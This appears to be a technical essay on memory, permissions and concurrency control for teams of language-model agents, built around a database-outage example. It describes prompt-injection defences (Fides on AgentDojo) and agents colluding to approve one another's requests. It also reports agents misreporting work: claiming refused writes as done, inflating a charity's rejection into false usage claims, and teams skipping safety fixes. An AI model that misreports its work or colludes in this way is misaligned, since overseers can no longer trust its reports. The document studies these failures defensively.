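Suppose the outage team can share every entry as soon as it is written, work separately and merge findings at 14:40, or exchange findings periodically. On the periodic schedule, the team first exchanges findings at 14:25, when each investigator has completed one direct check, and then every ten minutes. The repair agent may not restart anything before its first exchange or merge.

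| Schedule | When the repair agent can read the log agent's guess | When it can read the normal load measurement | Longest wait for a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shared | 14:10 | 14:25 | None |
| Separate, then merged | 14:40 | 14:40 | 35 minutes |
| Periodic exchange | 14:25 | 14:25 | 20 minutes at first, then 10 |

With constant sharing, the repair agent reads the guess before the measurement that contradicts it, and mistakenly restarts the server at 14:20. With periodic exchange, it receives both together, along with the release agent's report on the 13:50 release, and doesn't restart the server. A single merge would also prevent the restart, but customers would see errors for another 15 minutes.

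The agents should start exchanging findings after every investigator has finished its first check, with a time limit in case one gets stuck. If they went by the clock alone and exchanged findings every ten minutes from 14:05, the guess would reach the repair agent at 14:15 and the restart could go ahead as before. Restarts and decisions by the engineer should still go to everyone immediately, because other agents can't interpret their measurements without knowing about them.

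The choice depends on the task:

- **Always shared** suits tasks where agents can quickly verify progress, have a large enough budget to build on it, and can reverse mistakes cheaply. It also suits decisions and naming conventions that agents can't work out alone.
- **Separate, then merged** suits short tasks with several plausible answers and no reliable test of partial results, especially when the agents use different models.
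- **Periodic exchange** suits longer investigations in which early evidence is weak but later corrections are valuable. The outage is of this kind.

The evidence for periodic exchange among language-model agents is weaker than the experiment with people would suggest. *Ask on Demand* (2026) compared it with alternatives for teams of three agents working on the same task. In the paper's own method, an agent asks for help only when it needs a particular fact. It states what it needs, what it already knows and which decision depends on the answer. If a small trained model approves the request, the software consults the one colleague whose records match it best. Those records leave out anything the colleague heard from other agents. The table gives success rates for a larger and a smaller Qwen3.5 model on AppWorld, which involves tasks across several simulated apps, and WebShop, which involves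 finding products.

| Method | AppWorld, larger / smaller model | WebShop, larger / smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 53.9% / 27.5% | 42.5% / 27.2% |
| Periodic sharing | 54.7% / 24.7% | 42.7% / 29.7% |
| Selective shared memory | 54.4% / 31.4% | 43.5% / 28.3% |
| Help on request | 62.8% / 31.1% | 45.5% / 32.3% |

Periodic sharing had little effect with the larger model, and some differences in the table are within the variation between runs. Help on request did best in three of the four cases, but approving every request lowered the larger model's AppWorld score from 62.8% to 56.7%. The outage team could allow requests in addition to periodic sharing, so that the repair agent can ask for the database's load before a restart without reading everyone's working notes.

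### Signs of too much or too little sharing

*Ask on Demand* uses two measures that an outage team could calculate from its logs. Diversity is the average difference between the sets of resources that agents have opened. For two agents with sets A and B, the difference is

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or one minus the number of resources both opened divided by the number that either opened. Coverage is the number of different resources the whole team has opened.

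Suppose the database agent has checked the load and the open connections, while the release agent has checked the release record and the changed code. Their difference is 1, and together they cover four sources. If the release agent had read the log agent's note first and checked the load and connections instead of the changed code, the two agents would have two of their three sources in common. Their difference would be 1/3 and their coverage three, and neither would have checked the changed code, which contains the fault.

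Low diversity alone does not prove that agents share too much. On WebShop, agents that could ask for help had slightly lower diversity than independent agents, but they covered more products and found the right one more often. The measures are more useful together with other signs:

| Too much sharing | Too little sharing |
|---|---|
| Diversity and coverage both fall after an exchange | Agents repeat the same searches or failed attempts |
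| Estimates move closer together although nobody has made a new measurement | Corrections arrive after another agent has acted on the error |
| Agents stop checking sources that don't fit the leading explanation | Agents post findings that nobody reads |
| Prompts grow longer but results don't improve | Separate pieces of work pass their own tests but fail when merged |

If the signs in the left column appear, the team can delay the first exchange or share measurements without the conclusions drawn from them. If the signs in the right column appear, the team can shorten the interval or allow more requests. To check whether a change helped, an engineer can replay past outages under the old and new schedules with the same token budget, then compare the time to a correct diagnosis and the number of mistaken repairs.

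## Deciding who may write, and what kind of change

A schedule can delay the log agent's guess, but the guess still looks like any other entry in the store when it arrives. The log agent needed only the same permission to write it that the database agent needed to record a measurement. A write policy can treat guesses and measurements differently. In an article on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Zhongming Yu and Jishen Zhao point out that agents still lack a standard way to express such policies. A standard would have to let a policy specify whether access is read-only, append-only or read-write, and whether it covers a whole document or a single record.

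### Six grades of permission

The table refers to a curator, which is the agent, program or person that alone may write to the validated tier.

| Permission | What the agent can do | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | Read, but write nothing | Its tool calls can still change what others measure |
| Propose | Send claims to a queue that only the curator reads | It can persuade the curator or flood the queue |
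| Append | Add entries that others can read | Wrong or repeated claims can mislead readers and crowd better entries out of search results |
| Change own entries | Rewrite what it wrote earlier | It can alter a claim after others have relied on it |
| Change any entry | Rewrite other agents' entries | It can replace a correct finding with a guess |
| Delete | Remove entries | It can remove a correction, and readers won't know that anything is missing |

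MemClaw's trust levels grade how far an agent's writes reach, while these grades concern the kind of change.

Most agents only need to append. To correct a mistake, an agent can add a new entry and mark the old one as superseded, leaving the old text in place. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* recommends an append-only history with versions, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Few systems have another way to undo a bad write. Only 27 of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* covers offer any form of rollback.

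Superseding an entry needs its own permission. If the log agent can supersede the database agent's load measurement, and searches return only current entries, the log agent can in effect delete the measurement.

Since a restart also changes what other agents observe, the outage team's policy should cover the restart tool as well as the claim store:

| Writer | Working notes | Validated claims | Restart tool |
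|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics, log, release, database and network agents | Append, supersede own | Propose | Propose to the engineer |
| Repair agent | Append, supersede own | Propose | Run, if it relied only on validated claims |
| Curator | None | Append, supersede any | None |
| Engineer on duty | Append, delete | Append, supersede any, delete | Run |

The curator writes no working notes, so it never has to judge its own claims. The engineer can delete entries because an agent might copy a customer's personal details from the logs.

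Software can enforce a table like this, but someone has to decide what goes in it. *AC4A* (2026), which describes an access-control system for agents, leaves open which permissions a task should have. AWS warns that permissions drift if nobody reviews them after launch. It also warns against checking only the public interface, because tool results, messages between agents and automatic summaries can enter memory by other routes. A program that summarizes the team's notes also writes to memory, so it needs its own row in the table.

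### Biba's model, and why reading matters too

Kenneth Biba's integrity model, which MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) presents for the US Air Force, gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. If il(s) is the level of a program s and il(o) is the level of an object o, the strict version of the model has two main rules:

s may change o only if il(o) ≤ il(s)

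s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o)

Suppose working notes and the five investigators are at level 1, while validated claims, the restart tool, the repair agent and the curator are at level 2. The first rule stops the log agent from editing a validated claim. Without the second rule, the curator could still read a guess in the log agent's note, find it plausible and copy it into the validated claims. The guess would then have moved up a level without any agent breaking the first rule. MITRE compares the first danger to an assault with a knife and the second to poison in someone's food.

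The two rules together close the indirect route. If agent s₁ reads entry o₁ and then writes entry o₂,

il(o₂) ≤ il(s₁) ≤ il(o₁)

The same holds for every later reader and writer, so information can't reach a higher level no matter how many agents pass it on. The proof fails without the read rule, because that rule supplies the right-hand inequality.

Strict integrity hides a lot of useful information, so MITRE also considers two looser versions. The ring policy keeps only the write rule. The low-water mark policy lets a program read anything but lowers its level to match the least trusted thing it has read:

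il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

| Policy | Can the repair agent read the log agent's note? | Can it then restart the server? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Yes | Yes | A trusted agent can act on a guess or pass it on |
| Low-water mark | Yes | No | One careless read removes the permission until someone starts the agent afresh |
| Strict | No | Yes, but the note can't be the reason | The agent also misses useful working evidence |

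The low-water mark policy suits language models because a note can affect everything a model writes while the note remains in the prompt. *ClawMMU* (2026) applies the policy to agent memory by giving each derived entry the lowest authority among its sources. It also covers a case that older operating systems didn't face, in which an agent resumes from a saved checkpoint and restores a memory that someone has since revoked.

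An integrity level records how far the system trusts a source, not whether a claim is true. If the database agent misreads the load and the curator approves the result, Biba's rules will protect the error just as they would a correct measurement. The curator also cannot do its job under the strict or low-water mark policies, because it must read unverified proposals to promote them.

### Clark–Wilson and approved procedures

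David Clark and David Wilson proposed a solution in 1987, based on how businesses protect their accounts. In their model, people can change important data only by running procedures certified to take it from one valid state to another. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. A procedure that takes in unverified information must either turn it into valid data or reject it.

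The outage team's curator would therefore have no general editing tool. It would have one operation, `promote`, which works as follows:

1. The software checks that the caller is the curator and that someone else wrote the claim.
2. It runs the test that the claim must pass.
3. If the claim passes, the software adds it to the validated claims with the names of its author and approver. Otherwise it returns the claim to its author with a reason.
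4. It records the outcome in a log that neither of them can edit.

The first step is an example of separation of duties, the second main idea in Clark–Wilson. In a company, the employee who orders goods shouldn't also approve the payment. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents rely on, applies this rule to publishing. In its governed mode, even senior reviewers can't approve versions they wrote. The check runs in the code that changes a document's status, so a faulty user interface can't bypass it.

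Agents can formally satisfy this rule and still defeat it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that separation turns into self-approval when agents can approve one another's requests. If the log agent had a curator's rights, for example, it could ask the database agent to submit its guess for it and then approve the submission. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) therefore requires at least two independent parties before an entry gains authority, and they must use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate administrative domains. This stops one agent from posing as two, though two agents can still repeat the same wrong note.

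### Putting integrity labels on prompts

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Fides, a Microsoft system that applies integrity rules to language-model agents. Fides labels each piece of data T for trusted or U for untrusted. When it combines data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔:

T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

One untrusted note therefore makes the whole prompt untrusted, along with anything the model writes in response. Before a tool call with serious consequences, ordinary code checks the labels and blocks the call unless everything that led to it is trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) and *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command shell for agents, use the same two labels.

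For the outage team, the store would label validated claims T and working notes U. At 14:18 the log agent's note would change the label on the repair agent's prompt to U, and at 14:20 the software would block the restart.

This is the low-water-mark rule again, and on its own it would stop the repair agent from restarting anything after reading a single note. Fides reduces the problem by saving untrusted text in a variable and showing the agent only the variable's name, which the agent can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If the agent needs a fact from the text, a second model with no tools can read it and answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The policy may accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text, because a single bit leaves little room for a hidden instruction.

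That exception makes sense for prompt injection, the attack Fides is meant to stop, in which someone hides instructions in text an agent will read. It is much riskier with honest mistakes. The answer to "Is the database overloaded?" takes only one bit, and it would be wrong if it were based on the log agent's note. The outage team could use such answers to decide what to measure next, but shouldn't use them to justify a restart.

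Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with attacks hidden in the data. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without label checks. With the checks, no attack succeeded against any of their designs. However, they had marked as untrusted every type of field that the test's attacks used. A company has to choose its labels without knowing which fields attackers will use, and an attack through a source it wrongly trusts would pass the check.

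The checks also stopped agents from finishing legitimate work. This table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, label checks | Fides, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Fides recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the policy already allowed many tools to run on untrusted data and handling variables only made the work harder. Some of the loss came from the model's limits. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. But many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

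### Asking an agent to follow a rule, or enforcing it

Putting a rule in the prompt takes much less work than building labels and approved procedures. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how much less reliable it is. Their agents managed a simulated purchasing project over 44 turns. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one partway through, and sometimes mentioned a finished step again without asking the agent to repeat it. A run counted as a success only if the agent carried out every step it should have and no others.

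In the weakest condition, the agent had only its original instructions and the conversation. In the other three, the software also kept a record of which steps were done, blocked or cancelled. It displayed an accurate checklist, told the agent each turn what the record implied (such as "already done"), or did the latter and also refused any action that broke the rules. The table shows success rates for projects with ten steps, from 128 runs per cell.

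| How the record reached the agent | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Checklist displayed | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Instruction each turn | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Rules enforced | 98% | 98% | 95% |

In one run, the agent noted that the checklist already marked a step as done, then did the step again. An agent handling an outage could likewise read "load normal, do not restart" and still restart the server. Enforcement helped the smaller model most, because it followed instructions least reliably. With reasoning on, the differences between neighbouring rows were no longer statistically significant. The larger model's gain in going from instructions to enforcement also depended on a strict scoring rule, which counted an action as taken if the agent quoted the action's code while refusing to take it.

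Enforcement depends on an accurate record. When Zhang and colleagues introduced about two errors per run into the record, success fell from 98% to 41%. When they reworded the user's requests, the software misidentified about 2% of them, and success under enforcement fell from 100% to 78%. Agents with only the conversation or the checklist did no worse with the rewording.

Another test required recognising from free text when an action was due. The smaller model scored 63% with the conversation alone, 72% when it could see the record, and 55% when software enforced its own judgement. The software refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

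The study covered single agents, so its percentages don't transfer to a shared store, but they suggest which rules software should enforce and which questions to leave to judgement. The outage software can reliably enforce rules about who is calling, which tier an entry belongs to, whether its author is also its approver, and what label a prompt has. Deciding whether the error log supports a diagnosis requires judgement, and a hard rule based on a poor judgement would block good claims.

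The software also needs to tell agents immediately when it refuses an action. In 70 of 86 cases where it refused an action by the smaller model, the agent's reply still read as though the work was done. An immediate notice reduced this to 0 of 89 cases. Without such a notice, the log agent could tell the engineer that it had recorded a finding the store had rejected.

### The curator's queue

Suppose each of the six agents sends the curator one proposal a minute from 14:05, and the curator can check two a minute. After t minutes the backlog is

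B(t) = (6 − 2)t = 4t

If the curator works in order of arrival, a new proposal then waits 4t/2 = 2t minutes before its check begins.

| Proposal | Submitted | Already waiting | Check begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Database overloaded" | 14:10 | 20 | 14:20 |
| "Database load is normal" | 14:25 | 80 | 15:05 |

The queue favours early claims over later corrections. If the curator wrongly approves the guess at 14:20, it won't look at the contrary evidence for another 45 minutes, even though that evidence enters the queue at 14:25.

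To stop the backlog growing, the team has to send fewer proposals or check more of them. If each agent sent one proposal every three minutes, proposals would arrive as fast as the curator can check them, so the backlog from any burst would never clear. One every four minutes would lower arrivals to 1.5 a minute and leave some slack. Three curators could together check six a minute, but this would again leave no slack, and they might approve claims that contradict one another. Rushing the checks is the worst option, because a curator that approves everything labels claims as trusted without adding any evidence. Costa and colleagues note a similar risk when people have to confirm too many actions and grow tired of checking.

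The order in which the curator reviews proposals matters as well as the speed. The curator should first review any proposal that contradicts a validated claim and any claim that a pending restart depends on. With that rule, it could start on the normal load measurement within about 30 seconds. Agents might exploit the rule by marking everything urgent, so the software should set priorities using its own record of which claims other agents have used.

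The curator is also a single point of failure. If it stops working, the validated claims go out of date but still look authoritative. If it makes a mistake, all six agents receive the error with a trusted label, so the curator may influence them more strongly than they ever influenced one another. The team needs a time limit after which the engineer takes over the queue. Until then, agents can keep reading working notes, but the restart tool should stay locked to the repair agent.

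### When everyone may check

Sharing the curator's job among all six agents would remove the bottleneck, but each agent might then leave the checking to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this diffusion of responsibility in teams with one manager and eight programming agents. In one task, the team built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both.

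Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught a smaller share of cases than programs built by a single Mythos agent, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data. When an agent noticed that the program missed patients, teams were also less likely to fix it, often because the fault was outside that agent's assigned part.

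Having the programmers review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did telling each of them that they were personally responsible for safety. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better, raising the share of cases caught by about 26 points over the ordinary team across the five models. Adding a safety document written by the manager brought the gain to about 32 points. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, but Srinivasan and colleagues observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so the differences may not have caused the gap.

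The result was weaker in a second task, where agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. A safety lead alone made little difference there, and the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Combining the lead with the document still helped. All the models were Claude, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

The safety lead's authority to change any file seems to conflict with a strict write policy, but the lead needed it to get the faults it found fixed. The outage team can give its curator comparable authority without unrestricted editing. The curator should be able to supersede any validated claim through a logged procedure and to order a new measurement from any investigator. Its instructions should also make it responsible for keeping the validated claims consistent with the latest evidence, because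 a curator responsible only for its queue could approve every proposal correctly and still leave an outdated diagnosis in place.

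## Handling simultaneous and contradictory writes

A write policy decides which agents may change an entry, but two agents with permission can still erase or contradict each other's work. Suppose the outage team keeps a timeline for the engineer on duty, as a single text that all six agents may edit. By 14:26 it has reached version 7:

- 14:05: Checkout errors begin.
- 14:10: Database overloaded.
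- 14:20: Database server restarted.

The database agent has just found that the load is normal and wants to correct the second line. The release agent wants to add the 13:50 release.

1. At 14:26 both agents read version 7.
2. At 14:27 the database agent changes the second line to "No free database connections; load normal" and saves the whole text as version 8.
3. At 14:28 the release agent adds its line to its own copy of version 7 and saves the whole text as version 9.

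Version 9 includes the release, but "Database overloaded" is back and the correction is gone. Programmers call this a lost update. Both agents had permission to write, and neither got an error message.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced the loss of simultaneous writes in Letta, where several agents can share a block of text. In each of six rounds, four agents read a shared plan and tried to add a step to it. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared, leaving an average of one per round. Letta's documentation page *Shared memory* classes appending as safe and full rewrites as unsafe, because the last write replaces earlier ones. An agent can add a step by rewriting the whole block, which may explain the losses.

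### Three ways to keep both edits

The release agent needs two minutes to read the timeline and prepare its edit. The table replays the same edits under three common safeguards.

| Safeguard | What happens to the release agent | Finishes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | It overwrites version 8 | 14:28 | The correction is gone |
| Lock | It waits until 14:27, then reads version 8 | 14:29 | One minute of waiting |
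| Version check | The store refuses its edit at 14:28, and it starts again from version 8 | 14:30 | Two minutes of work done twice |
| Append-only log | It adds a separate entry | 14:28 | The wrong line and its correction both remain |

A lock gives one agent at a time the right to edit. Locks work well in databases, where an edit takes milliseconds, but an agent may take minutes between reading and writing. If all six agents wanted to edit the timeline at once and each held the lock for two minutes, the last would wait ten minutes. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had agents lock a shared coordination file, and twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Some agents failed to release their locks, others edited the file without one, and Cursor found that more prompting didn't help. If a team uses locks, the software, rather than the agents, should acquire and release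 them.

Locks can also cause deadlock, in which two agents each wait for something the other has locked. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of agents on ten pairs of office and server-maintenance tasks, chosen so that the agents would interfere with each other. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. Locks prevented most of the failures but caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run, and the pairs finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after the other.

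With a version check, agents read freely, and the store accepts an edit only if the version the agent read is still current. In Lyu and colleagues' test, this led to 0.95 restarts per run. The pairs of agents worked at 0.93 times the speed of agents taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens, because each conflict made an agent repeat its whole task.

Retries use far fewer tokens when conflicts are rare. Khan measured them in 155 sessions in which up to 16 GPT-4o mini agents competed for the same entries. The percentage increase in tokens was about 1.08 times the percentage of writes refused, or roughly one repeated piece of work per refusal. At that rate, a team would use about 11% more tokens if its store refused one write in ten, and about 54% more if it refused half.

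The software should record which version the agent read, because a model may report the wrong number. If the release agent read version 7 but wrote "8" in its request, its edit would pass the check and erase the correction. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this with small models that proposed changes to computer systems. Unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of decisions when the software relied on the model's number, and in none when it recorded the number itself.

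Version checks also block many safe actions. In scripted tests by Zheng and colleagues, a version check blocked 80% of the agent's actions when another process had made a harmless change just beforehand, though that share depends on the mix of changes in the test. Checking the condition that made the action safe, instead of the version number, blocked none of these actions. However, this check missed five other hazards, none of which the written conditions covered.

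Letta's targeted edit is a simple check of this kind. It replaces one passage and fails only if that passage has changed. If the database agent had used this edit and the release agent had appended its change, the timeline would have kept both changes without a retry.

### Append-only logs and supersession

An append-only log keeps every entry, but readers have to work out which ones still hold. If the repair agent searches for the state of the database, it may get the 14:10 guess, the 14:27 correction or both.

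Marking the old entry as superseded reduces this clutter, because ordinary searches can then skip it. Two agents might replace the same entry at the same moment and leave two "current" versions, so the store also needs a version check here that accepts a replacement only if the old entry is still current.

A log of separate entries also needs a rule for combining them into one list. Khan examined a fault in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which a to-do list appeared during a run but vanished at the end because a later step had overwritten it with an empty value. The repair was a merge rule that keeps earlier items. Khan gave a machine-checked proof that a rule of this type, which appends every contribution to the list, never loses one. The repair then clashed with another component that defined the same list differently, so all components have to agree on the rule.

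### Stale reads

An agent can act on outdated information even if the store keeps every write. Suppose that at 14:40 the repair agent reads that the faulty release is still running and spends two minutes preparing a command to roll back one release. At 14:41 the release agent records that the engineer has already rolled back the faulty release. At 14:42 the repair agent's command rolls back a second release that had no fault.

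Khan calls this stale generation. It occurs when agent i reads an entry and agent j changes it before i has finished its own write:

read time of i < write time of j < write time of i

and the value that i read differs from the value that j wrote. Giving the repair agent a perfect copy of the store at 14:40 would not help, since its information was correct then. The store has to check again at 14:42, or prevent the entry from changing in the meantime.

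The time an agent spends thinking makes stale generation much more likely than in ordinary programs. How often it happens also depends on how a team of agents shares information. Khan found no stale generation in 600 recorded runs of existing multi-agent systems, few of which had agents reading and rewriting the same entries. In a test where a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, it occurred in 90 of 100 sessions.

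A stale read doesn't always change the result. When Khan gave agents the up-to-date text instead, those reviewing a document changed their conclusions in all 43 cases, but those writing their own definitions did so in none of 100. Checks are therefore most valuable for agents that judge or act on other agents' work, such as the repair agent.

### What a consistency guarantee promises

Yu and colleagues explain that, in computer hardware, a consistency model specifies when and in what order one processor's writes become visible to others. They argue that agent memory needs a similar guarantee, plus a rule for what an agent should do when it reads conflicting or outdated entries.

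MemClaw, the commercial memory service whose partitions failed some leakage tests, offers a guarantee of the first kind. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that all eight test entries written in MemClaw's "strong" mode appeared in the first search after the write had finished. Writes were slower in this mode, with a median of 1.8 seconds and more than 19 seconds for the slowest 1% in a busier test. The guarantee covers only new searches, so a repair agent that had searched at 14:40 and was still preparing its command would get no warning of a later write.

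Yu and colleagues observed that nobody had formally defined consistency for multi-agent memory. Khan has since done so for agents that share a single store, with five levels that each add one protection:

| Level | Failure it newly rules out | Example in the outage |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The timeline loses a correction |
| L1 | Stale generation | The repair agent goes back a second release |
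| L2 | Causal cascade: work survives after the system cancels the write it relied on | The store cancels the log agent's note, but a repair plan based on it stays in force |
| L3 | Tool-effect reordering: actions take effect in the wrong order | A restart begins before the command to pause checkouts has taken effect |
| L4 | Phantom tool: an agent calls a tool that disappeared while it was thinking | The engineer withdraws the restart tool just before the repair agent calls it |

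For each level above L0, a proof-checking program confirmed that a particular design excludes the listed failures, under stated assumptions. The levels are ordered partly for convenience, and a team could choose L4's protection for tools without all the others.

The practical evidence is strongest for the lower levels. Khan ran L1 designs with working agents and replayed 120 sessions in which a supervisor had withdrawn a plan. Work based on the withdrawn plan survived in all 120 sessions without protection and in none with the L2 design.

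For L3, Khan tested the component that runs several tool calls at once in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. With simulated delays, the actions took effect in the wrong order in 24 of 33 batches. In one type of run, the system sent live traffic to a database before creating it. The conversation record still listed the results in the intended order, so an engineer reading it would have missed the fault. Running the calls one at a time removed the problem in all 33 batches but lost the speed of running them in parallel. The L4 design has so far run only on artificial schedules.

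### Conflicts between different records

Agents can produce an inconsistent result even when they write to different records. In one of Lyu and colleagues' tests, agent A had to repair every service running a faulty software image. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one service, using whatever image that service was running.

Agent A listed the faulty services before agent B created the new copy, and B read the image before A had repaired it. Both reported success, but the new copy was running the faulty image and would soon have served customers. Neither agent had overwritten the other, so a version check on the records they wrote would have passed. Detecting the conflict requires also tracking what each agent read.

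Lyu and colleagues' own system tracks reads and notifies an agent when something it has read changes. The agent then decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work. In this test, B received the new image name and corrected its copy.

| Method | Time | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No |
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Yes |
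| Version checks on everything read | 63.7 s | Yes |
| Notification and repair | 32.8 s | Yes |

Across all ten task pairs, agents that received notices were 1.4 times as fast as agents that worked in turn, and used 15% more tokens. In five of 100 runs, an agent misjudged whether a notice mattered. For a restart or a rollback, the outage team should therefore combine notices with a check that the software enforces.

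Contradictions in ordinary language are harder to detect because the software may not identify two records as being about the same thing. The log agent's "Database overloaded" and the database agent's "Load normal" are stored under separate names, so neither replaces the other and no version check compares them. Agents might also use different names for the same database, such as "orders-db" and "the checkout database". *Cross-agent memory sharing*, a guide from the database company Neo4j, recommends matching programs for finding such pairs but warns that these programs don't replace proper handling of simultaneous writes.

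*Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* points out that even when every agent ends up with the same copy of the store, that copy can still break a rule that spans several records. For example, all six agents could have the same two claims about the database, one of which is wrong.

### When a correction looks like a duplicate

Memory systems often save space by rejecting near-duplicates, which they detect with a numerical measure of how similar two texts are. They can therefore reject a correction as a duplicate. For example, "The database is overloaded" and "The database is not overloaded" differ by only one word but mean opposite things.

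MemClaw's developers and their university colleagues found this problem when they tested how the service handles contradictions. They wrote 100 facts, such as the region where a service runs, and gave each two conflicting values. They submitted each pair once with a short delay and once simultaneously, for 200 conflicts and 400 writes. Every write also stated its subject, property and value in separate fields, so the software could recognise a conflict without interpreting the sentence.

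| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Writes rejected as duplicates | 206 of 400 |
| Conflicts in which both writes got in | 90 of 200 |
| Correct supersession when both got in | 90 of 90 |
| Conflicts detected in total | 98 of 200 |

The total exceeds 90 because the delayed and simultaneous versions of a fact shared a subject and property. In eight cases, only one write of a pair succeeded, but it conflicted with a write from the other version.

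The contradiction detector therefore worked whenever it received both claims. The problem was that MemClaw rejected duplicates before saving an entry and looked for contradictions only afterwards. In the outage, the store could reject the database agent's 14:25 correction as a duplicate of the 14:10 guess, leaving the guess as the only entry. The agent might even take "duplicate" to mean that the store already had its finding.

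The size of the effect is uncertain. Most of the rejected texts were exact duplicates, partly because the test generator produced too little variety, and the researchers could not separate the effect of duplication from that of contradiction. The first and second writes of a pair were also rejected about equally often, which suggests that many rejections were unrelated to the conflict between the two.

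The researchers propose checking for contradictions first when a write has separate fields, or making the duplicate check less strict for such writes. For the outage team, the first option could work like this:

1. The software looks for current entries with the same subject and property, such as the checkout database and its load.
2. If the value differs, it treats the new entry as a possible contradiction and saves it, however similar the wording.
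3. If the value is the same, it runs the duplicate check.
4. It performs the comparison and the save as one step, so that two simultaneous writes can't both find the store empty.

The first step works only for properties that have one value at a time. A server has one current load but may depend on several other programs, so a second dependency doesn't contradict the first.

In the MemClaw test, correct supersession meant that the newer entry replaced the older one. This rule suits facts that change, such as which release is running. It works poorly for diagnoses, because the log agent could repeat its guess at 14:30, which would replace the measurement from 14:25. When two diagnoses conflict, the store should keep both and link them as disputed, so that the repair agent can't retrieve one without the other.

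## Keeping hypotheses apart from validated knowledge

Linking two conflicting diagnoses as disputed helps only if each still includes its caveats when another agent reads it, and agents' memories tend to lose caveats. For example, the log agent might write "Database possibly overloaded, load not measured", and a program that summarizes the store every few minutes might shorten this to "Database overloaded". Every agent that then reads the summary gets the conclusion without the reason to doubt it.

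### How a guess becomes a fact

Kozobarich's Asterisk essay *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how agents condense their memories in the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which 27 agents pursue shared goals for eight hours a day. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent writes a shorter version and continues from that. Within a session, it can still compare a memory with its log of actions, but after several rounds of summarizing, often only the conclusion is left.

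During a project on global poverty, the agents built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded the reply as "social proof" that the tool was useful, and noted in memory that all future outreach should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million people. The Village isn't a controlled experiment, so the episode shows that a claim can grow this way, but not how often it does.

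Commercial memory products can remove doubts in a single step. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to extract facts from conversations. Both turned a casual remark that a user called Alice had been promoted to administrator into a flat statement that she was one, in all five wordings tried. A simpler store that saved the original text kept the hedge. Kwon then built sessions in which Alice had since lost her administrator rights but nobody had mentioned it. An agent deciding on access requests wrongly granted 11 of 16 with mem0's memory and 12 of 16 with LangMem's.

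In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that repeatedly rewrote a text memory to condense their past work sometimes improved briefly, then performed worse than agents with no memory. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) notes that memory entries in current designs don't distinguish validated claims from speculation, which makes faulty memories hard to catch.

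### The claim record

The remedy is to save each claim as a record, with its standing in separate fields. The log agent's note from 14:10 needs two records, because "the database is overloaded" and "this is causing the checkout errors" could each be wrong without the other. The first might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The checkout database is overloaded | Log agent |
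| Status | Proposed | Store software |
| Author and time | Log agent, 14:10 | Store software |
| Evidence | Link to a saved copy of the error log, 14:05 to 14:10 | Log agent |
| Assumptions | Connections run out because of heavy load | Log agent |
| Check passed | None | The program that runs the check |
| Expiry | 14:30 or the next restart, whichever comes first | Store software |

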